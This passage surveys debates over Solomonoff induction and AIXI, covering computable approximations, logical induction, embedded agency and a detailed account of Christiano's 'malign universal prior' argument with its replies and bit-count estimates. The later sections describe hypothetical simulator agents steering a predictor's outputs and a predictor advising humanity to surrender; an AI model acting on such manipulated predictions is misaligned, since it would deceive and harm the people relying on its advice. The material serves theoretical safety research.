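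Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They suggest that it is at least as natural to interpret it as ignorance, a reading that sometimes gives values that are easier to approximate, though they admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. Sterkenburg regards semimeasures as mainly a formal device for escaping the diagonal argument, and asks why a binary sequence that can encode anything wouldn't also encode the end of the world. That seems right as an account of where semimeasures came from, but an agent still needs a value for each action, which this account doesn't provide.

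### Can an unreachable ideal guide anyone?

Leike and Hutter accept Solomonoff's "gold standard" defence only if the ideal agent is at least limit-computable, since otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research. Sterkenburg doubts that limit-computability is enough, because anyone who uses such a method has to stop improving the estimate at some point and make a prediction. If a computable rule determines when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. Without such a rule, no one could use the method in the first place.

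According to Sterkenburg, Sven Neth's 2023 objection about convergence poses a dilemma for defenders of Solomonoff induction. When critics say the choice of machine is arbitrary, defenders reply that the priors from different machines converge with enough data. When critics say the method is uncomputable, defenders point to computable approximations. But the approximations need not converge, so defenders can't use both replies together.

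For example, suppose a pattern of alternating bits takes 8 bits to encode on one machine and 9 on another. If both mixtures exclude hypotheses longer than 8 bits, the second loses this pattern. Suppose its only remaining hypothesis that fits the data is a fair coin. After a long run of alternating bits, the first predictor is almost certain of the next bit, while the second gives it 50% no matter how long the run continues. The full mixtures would eventually agree, because both contain the pattern. Raising the cut-off to 9 bits fixes this case, but every computable approximation fails to learn some computable pattern, and two approximations can fail on different ones.

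All of a physical agent's behaviour comes from its approximation of M. A defender could say that M is still the agent's real prior and the approximation only a way of calculating it, but it is hard to see what would make this true.

Sterkenburg adds that any computable method of prediction, however poor, can count as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, because someone can design a universal machine on which that method is the only program short enough to make the cut-off. Describing machine learning as a field that is approaching Solomonoff's ideal therefore tells us very little. He thinks that, as advice, the ideal amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible, and he asks whether that advice required so much mathematics.

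An ideal that cannot be computed can still be useful. Philosophers who study rationality often start from norms that no human could satisfy, such as perfectly consistent beliefs, and then ask how limited reasoners might come closer. Treated as a limit, M can also help organise the study of practical methods, whatever form they take, because it describes what a predictor would do as its restrictions on program length and running time were lifted.

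The cut-off versions also keep one guarantee. The log-loss bound from the beginning of the theory holds for any collection of predictors, including finite ones. A mixture of all programs up to 30 bits long, each with a fixed time limit, loses at most 20 bits more than any 20-bit program in the collection, on any data. This guarantee applies from the first prediction, so it doesn't depend on convergence. It also makes Neth's dilemma less serious. If one machine can simulate another with an interpreter of c bits, then raising the first machine's cut-off by c bits, with enough extra running time, brings in every program in the second machine's mixture. The first machine's mixture then loses at most c bits more in total than the second's, although their predictions may still disagree forever.

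This is useful but takes a lot of computation, since each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs to run. There are about a billion at 30 bits and about 10^30 at 100 bits. The guarantee also doesn't help in choosing which programs to include in a collection small enough to run. Sterkenburg concludes that researchers would do better to study the assumptions built into each learning method than to aim for universality, and he is right for anyone choosing between two practical methods.

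### What approximations have shown

Hutter proposed the first computable version of AIXI, called AIXItl, in the paper that introduced AIXI. AIXItl considers every program of up to l bits that takes at most t steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of future reward, and AIXItl admits only programs that it can prove never overestimate this reward. It then takes the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate. The computing time per cycle is on the order of t × 2^l, which rules out practical use, and AIXItl also requires a large initial search for proofs. Wyeth and Hutter note that results on its convergence to AIXI depend on the strength of the proof system.

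Monte Carlo AIXI, which Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011, ran on ordinary computers. It replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller set of rules that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent ones, still giving simpler rules more weight. Instead of searching every possible future, it sampled some at random. The agent learned to play several small games from experience, including tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which it saw only part of the maze. This was a good demonstration that a single design could learn different tasks. But restricting the set of rules to make the agent practical also meant giving up the claim that it could learn every computable pattern.

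In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained several kinds of neural network, including transformers (the design behind large language models), to predict the output of random programs. The programs ran on a universal machine with a limit on the number of computation steps. Larger networks predicted better, and some of what they learned carried over to other kinds of sequence. The experiment shows that networks can learn part of a bounded version of Solomonoff's prior, though that version still depends on the choice of machine and time limit.

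In 2025, Chris Mingard and colleagues asked whether ordinary networks already favour simplicity before any training. They studied Boolean functions, which turn a row of yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer. With seven inputs, for instance, each function is a table of 128 answers, so there are 2^128 possible functions. They set a network's parameters at random many times and recorded how often each function appeared. As Sterkenburg reports, the probability of a function f roughly followed 2^(−K̃(f)), where K̃ is an estimate of complexity based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens data by exploiting repetition. The pattern held when they chose the random parameters in different ways. Mingard and colleagues saw a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction and suggested exploring the link.

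Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may be important but objects to this reading of it. Lempel-Ziv compression measures one kind of simplicity, which can differ greatly from Kolmogorov complexity. A short program can generate the digits of pi, but they contain so little repetition that Lempel-Ziv compresses them hardly better than random digits. Since every computable predictor favours simplicity by some measure, matching one measure doesn't give the network Solomonoff's guarantees. Explaining the success of neural networks would require evidence that this particular bias suits the data people give them, which Solomonoff's theorems can't provide.

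### Worlds that no program describes

M's convergence theorem assumes that a computable process, possibly a random one, generates the data, but real data may not come from such a process. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are".

M can predict some uncomputable sequences well. One example is the sequence whose nth bit is 1 if the nth program, in a numbered list of all programs, eventually stops, and 0 if it doesn't. No program can print the whole sequence, but a program can print the first million bits if it is given the count of programs that stop among the first million. It runs them all until that many have stopped, then prints 1 for those and 0 for the rest. Its two inputs, a million and the count, take little more than 20 bits each, so M's total log loss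 over those million bits is tiny.

The diagonal sequence for M itself is much worse. It is uncomputable because M is, and M loses at least one bit on every step, though not much more, since the mixture contains a fair coin. A defender can cite the log-loss bound, which compares M with its computable rivals and holds on this sequence too. This answers Schervish if the aim is to do as well as any method that people could use. But M is not such a method, so the defence raises the problem of approximation again.

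### Uncertainty about logic

An agent with unlimited computing power is also never uncertain about the result of a calculation. The 10^100th decimal digit of pi, for example, follows from the definition of pi, so an ideal reasoner of Solomonoff's kind could work it out without observing anything. A person or a computer can't do that, and might sensibly give each possible digit a probability of 10%. Solomonoff's theory gives no way to judge whether that is reasonable, because it assumes that the consequences of every hypothesis are already known. Real reasoners are often in this position, since a scientist can write down a theory in full and still not know what it predicts.

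Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction in 2016 to fill this gap. They treat probabilities as prices in a market. A contract on a mathematical statement pays 1 if the statement is true, and its price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for that statement. The prices meet their standard if no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, if the market kept giving each digit of pi a 30% chance of being a seven, but only a tenth of the digits were sevens, a trader could profit indefinitely by betting against sevens. Prices that meet the standard must therefore eventually improve.

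Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets this standard. Its prices on any day are computable, and in the limit they become consistent probabilities. For sequences that the axioms don't constrain, those limiting probabilities dominate M up to a constant factor. This is consistent with Putnam's argument because the limit is uncomputable. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and the theory doesn't establish how soon the prices become good. The theory does at least set a standard for reasoners who haven't finished calculating, which M, by construction, cannot do.

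## Agents inside the world, and the malign prior argument

A real agent runs on a physical machine that other things in the world can inspect, alter or destroy. AIXI's definition leaves this out. Every environment in its mixture is a program that takes AIXI's actions as input, so the actions always come from outside the environment. AIXI can't be part of one of these environments either, because no program can carry out AIXI's calculations.

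### The anvil problem

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic". A dualistic agent is like someone playing a video game, who affects the game's world only by pressing buttons and learns about it only from the screen. In the usual example of what might go wrong, a robot running an approximation of AIXI can't represent the idea that its choices depend on the computer in its chest, so it might drop an anvil on the computer to see what happens.

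According to Cole Wyeth, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI wouldn't do this, since people who believed in immaterial souls mostly got along fine. Wyeth instead changes the agent slightly. If something makes ordinary AIXI take an action it wouldn't have chosen, it accepts that action as part of its history and plans from there. Wyeth's version ignores the record of its actions and recalculates what it would have chosen. When engineers tamper harmlessly with its computer, it sees its arm go left after it chose right, and it learns which physical events interfere with its choices. It can then infer that a falling anvil would interfere permanently. Wyeth proved that this agent copes with any computable interference as well as AIXI would if the interference were part of its environment. But the proof assumes exact calculation, and the engineers must tamper with the robot's computer before the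 robot gets near an anvil.

### Agents that predict themselves

Another approach is to have the agent predict its own actions and percepts as a single sequence. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) found that this can fail with M in one of the simplest environments, where each percept copies the last action. For some sequences of actions, the agent never reliably learns the rule, and its total log loss on the percepts grows without limit, while ordinary AIXI's loss on the same percepts is bounded. If M's predictions are rescaled at each step to sum to one, the agent learns every computable deterministic environment, whatever the actions. In the failure they found, an adversary chooses the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent's own choices would ever produce such a sequence.

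Reflective oracles are a more thorough repair. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. If a program could look up a prediction of its own output, it could do the opposite, as in Putnam's diagonal argument. The oracle avoids this problem by sometimes answering at random. When asked whether a program will print 1 with a probability above 1/2, it must answer correctly if the probability is higher or lower than 1/2, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly 1/2. A program that asks about itself and does the opposite can then print 1 half the time without contradiction.

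In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave AIXI and its environments access to the same reflective oracle. The agent's hypotheses can then include worlds that contain the agent. At least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, so a program can approximate this version of AIXI, though the agent still needs unlimited computing power.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines reflective oracles with self-prediction and extends the theory to several agents that predict one another. Suppose two identical agents play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do, and so cooperates. The universal prior supports this reasoning because a world of similar agents takes a shorter program to describe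 than a world of dissimilar ones. Decision theorists have long disputed whether a choice should count as evidence in this way, and the paper sides with those who think it should.

### Christiano's argument

Solomonoff induction takes no actions, so it might seem safe from these problems. But some of its hypotheses are worlds with agents in them, and those agents may care what it predicts. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who also helped to develop reflective oracles, made this argument in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?* It goes as follows:

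1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes. The universal prior takes no account of running time, so these programs get a lot of weight however slow they are.
2. In some of these universes, agents with goals evolve and gradually take control of most of what is around them.
3. Some of the agents discover that their physics is simple. They realise that their behaviour affects the universal prior, and they work out who in other universes relies on that prior for important decisions.
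4. They choose a part of their universe that a short program might read out, and write there the data that one of those users has seen so far.
5. When the user faces an important decision, they write whatever continuation will push the decision their way.

A prior is malign if hypotheses like this carry much of its weight. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), which restates Christiano's argument, Mark Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then turns on the user need not be longer than one that simply predicts well. The program contains only the universe, and the agents who evolve there decide for themselves when to deviate.

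### Counting the bits

Suppose someone uses M to predict the data from a camera. The intended hypothesis simulates our universe and reads out the camera's data. Our physical laws may be short, but the program also has to find this camera in the universe and turn its physical state into bits. The malign hypothesis needs the laws of another universe, a rule for reading data out of it, and enough information to single out this camera's data from all the data the agents might imitate. Both programs have printed the same data so far, so a malign program 10 bits shorter keeps its 1,024-to-1 advantage in prior weight.

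The log-loss bound doesn't rule this out. When the agents deviate, M gives the true outcome a probability of about 1/1,025, which is a loss of 10 bits, and their program drops out of the mixture. The bound allows a total loss as large as the length of the true program, so it permits many such errors.

Xu tried to estimate the length of a malign program using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. Xu guessed that the rule, a starting pattern and a way of reading the output might take 16 bytes, and gave a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate, because Xu assumes that a pattern in an 8-by-8 square can lead to intelligent life.

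The agents also save bits by imitating only data that matter to them. Xu guessed that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours the agents' own universe, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By these estimates, ignoring all other data saves the agents 30 to 40 bits. The intended hypothesis can't save these bits, because nothing in our physics distinguishes cameras whose data feed important decisions.

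### Whether the agents can control the output

A 2021 reply, *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, objects that the agents can't know how to send their message. In a standard Turing machine, the simulated universe is on work tapes, and the machine writes its predictions on a separate output tape that doesn't affect the work tapes. The agents therefore never see the output. For every machine that writes a 1 in a given situation, an equally probable machine writes a 0.

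Christiano answered in the comments that this symmetry doesn't matter. If the agents encode their message in photons of two frequencies, a machine that reads the frequencies the wrong way round reverses the whole message, including the part meant to match the past data, so M discards it. The machines that read the frequencies correctly give exactly the prediction the agents want.

The agents also don't need to be confident about where the output comes from. Their best guess only has to be more probable than a rule that happens to read one particular camera, which nobody built to be easy for a Turing machine to read. The agents can also write the message in many places at once. The critic came to accept that the agents have some control over the output, because it is probably simple relative to their world, but thought this control was very slight.

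They also disagreed about whether the agents would find it worth the effort to act. Christiano pointed out that the agents could use fewer resources on average by acting with a probability of only 1 percent. This would divide the weight of their hypothesis by 100, a loss of about 7 bits (log₂ 100). The critic replied that buying a $100 pair of shoes with 1 percent probability costs $1 on average, but also provides only a hundredth of a pair on average. Christiano answered that influence isn't proportional to weight. If the malign hypothesis has 1,000 times the weight of the intended one, it accounts for 99.9 percent of the prediction, and halving its weight reduces that only to 99.8 percent.

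Near the end of the exchange, the critic estimated how many bits each part of the story needs. The critic compared the malign program with an honest one that looks for data important to decision-makers and prints them without ever deviating. Both programs would need the same extra bits to pick out one camera, so those bits cancel.

| What the program has to specify | Critic's estimate in bits |
|---|---|
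| A universe where agents evolve | 18 |
| An output that hasn't started before they can act | 18 |
| A correct guess by the agents about the output | 40 |
| Their decision to imitate important data | 15 |
| Their decision to deviate | 5 |
| **Malign program, total** | **96** |
| **Honest program** | **30** |

On these figures, the honest program has a 66-bit advantage, so the malign one hardly matters. Christiano proposed replacing the first three rows with a program that searches many worlds for patterns that agents could have made on purpose. He thought this search would almost certainly be simpler than a search for important predictions. The critic agreed that the change would save a lot of bits, and made a preliminary guess that the two searches were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. The critic's range for the third row alone was 18 to 150 bits, so the estimates are too uncertain to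 settle the question.

Christiano conceded another weakness, which is that the user of the prior may only be reasoning about the agents, not running them. In that case, the agents have a motive to act only if they think their choices are connected to that reasoning. If no agents think this way, he wrote, "the whole argument breaks down".

### Whether they can compute what they want to influence

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different objection in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument* (2024). The agents can influence the universal prior, but it is uncomputable and they live inside computable programs. They therefore can't simulate anyone who uses it, so they can't work out which outputs would serve their goals. They could simulate people who use a practical substitute, but they couldn't influence it, because a practical method would favour fast programs and the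 agents' program is extremely slow, since it simulates a whole universe.

One commenter replied that approximate knowledge is enough. One of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials will decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government. Chess programs can also play well with a crude model of the opponent's replies several moves ahead.

nostalgebraist answered that a small approximation error can sometimes change the whole result. For example, a calculation of the forces on a wing goes badly wrong if it leaves out the thin layer of air next to the surface. The agents would have to approximate a prior that contains agents approximating the prior, and so on, and the errors might grow at each level.

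Reflective oracles would let the agents reason about such a loop exactly, but another commenter suspected that the agents could then send only random noise. An agent that always does the opposite of what the oracle predicts forces the oracle to answer at random. The reply was that messages could carry information in other situations. For example, if only two of 2^100 possible actions are consistent with the oracle's predictions, knowing those two conveys 99 bits. Nobody in the discussion had a formal model that could show which case applies.

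The objection is strongest when Christiano's argument is applied to predictors that people could build, because a predictor with a strict time limit can't run a program that has to simulate billions of years of evolution before it prints anything.

### Whether more data would solve the problem

More data may not remove the problem, because it counts against only the agents who have already deviated. Christiano accepts that data will refute hypotheses that read from a simple place from the start, but he worries about hypotheses that stay accurate until a critical prediction.

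Wyeth argues in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) that a hypothesis in which the agents intervene at a particular moment has to specify that moment, and only a limited number of moments have short descriptions. Such moments become rarer as time passes, so a user who has seen no intervention should gradually stop expecting one. But this happens slowly, and the fear of an intervention could affect important decisions for many years. Wei Dai, whose comment Wyeth quotes, suggested that the agents could keep up their weight by ending each simulation after an intervention and starting a new one from a point where nothing had yet gone wrong.

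Data may not help when the user's choice depends on the prediction. Suppose M predicts that signing a treaty will lead to disaster, and the user therefore doesn't sign. The prediction is never tested, so the hypothesis behind it keeps its weight. The dogmatic prior controls AIXI in much the same way, through a threat that AIXI never tests. A commenter on Wyeth's post pointed out that a malign hypothesis could make false predictions only about actions the user was unlikely to take.

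Another commenter suggested a policy of never giving in to simulators, which would leave them no reason to simulate anyone. The reply was that the user wouldn't recognise the threat as manipulation, because to the user it would be a belief about what the world will do next, and any decision procedure has to start from some beliefs.

### A more general simulation argument

David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that the universal prior isn't essential to the problem. In Matolcsi's story, humanity asks an honest, superintelligent predictor whether its president will be happier in ten years if humanity fights some aliens or gives in to their demands. By ordinary reasoning, war is the better choice. But the predictor thinks it is probably in a simulation, because simulating one predictor takes little compute and a civilisation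 could do it millions of times. It also concludes that the likeliest simulators have values closer to the aliens'. They would reward advice to surrender by showing the predictor a satisfied president. The predictor therefore predicts that the president will be happier if humanity surrenders, and humanity does.

The argument uses the universal prior only when there are infinitely many worlds and the predictor needs some way to weigh them. The prior weights worlds by program length, so a single simulation in a very simple universe can count for as much as millions of simulations in the original story.

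Matolcsi mostly blames the question humanity asked, which was what the predictor would probably observe. A decision made in the real world affects far more than one made in a simulation that takes little compute. If each possibility were also weighted by how much depended on the decision, the real world could outweigh the simulations even if it were improbable. This weighting would protect a decision-maker who could apply it, but Solomonoff induction outputs only probabilities. And if the general argument is sound, replacing M with another prior wouldn't be enough, because any predictor that accepted the simulation argument could be manipulated.

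### How the argument depends on embeddedness

Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument on the grounds that M reasons correctly. On this view, if M gives significant weight to the possibility of simulators, then so should we, and their influence on its predictions is ordinary evidence. Conversations with other researchers, especially Sam Eisenstat, partly changed Wyeth's mind.

Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that the predictor is running on a computer. Under its prior M, the data could come from inside a star or from a cloud of dust. A hypothesis about our universe therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to a predictor on an inhabited planet. The malign hypothesis needs few extra bits for most of that information, because simulators who want to influence decisions will imitate only the data of decision-makers. This gives the malign hypothesis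 an undue advantage, because M leaves out information that anyone who builds a predictor already has.

By this reasoning, a predictor that knew it was a computer inside its world would give the simulators less of an advantage. This knowledge wouldn't remove the threat entirely, since their universe might still have simpler laws than ours.

Wyeth still doubts that the advantage is large enough. The simulators' universe must be simple, produce intelligent life and have a great deal of computing power, and its inhabitants must care about what happens in other universes. Demski added that life may have to evolve fairly quickly, because it can take many bits to specify a very late time. Xu had argued that specifying a late time takes few bits, since some enormous numbers have short descriptions, but the time would have to be one when the agents were ready to send their message.

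No one has proved that the universal prior is malign, or that it isn't. Wyeth sees no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but guesses that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice".
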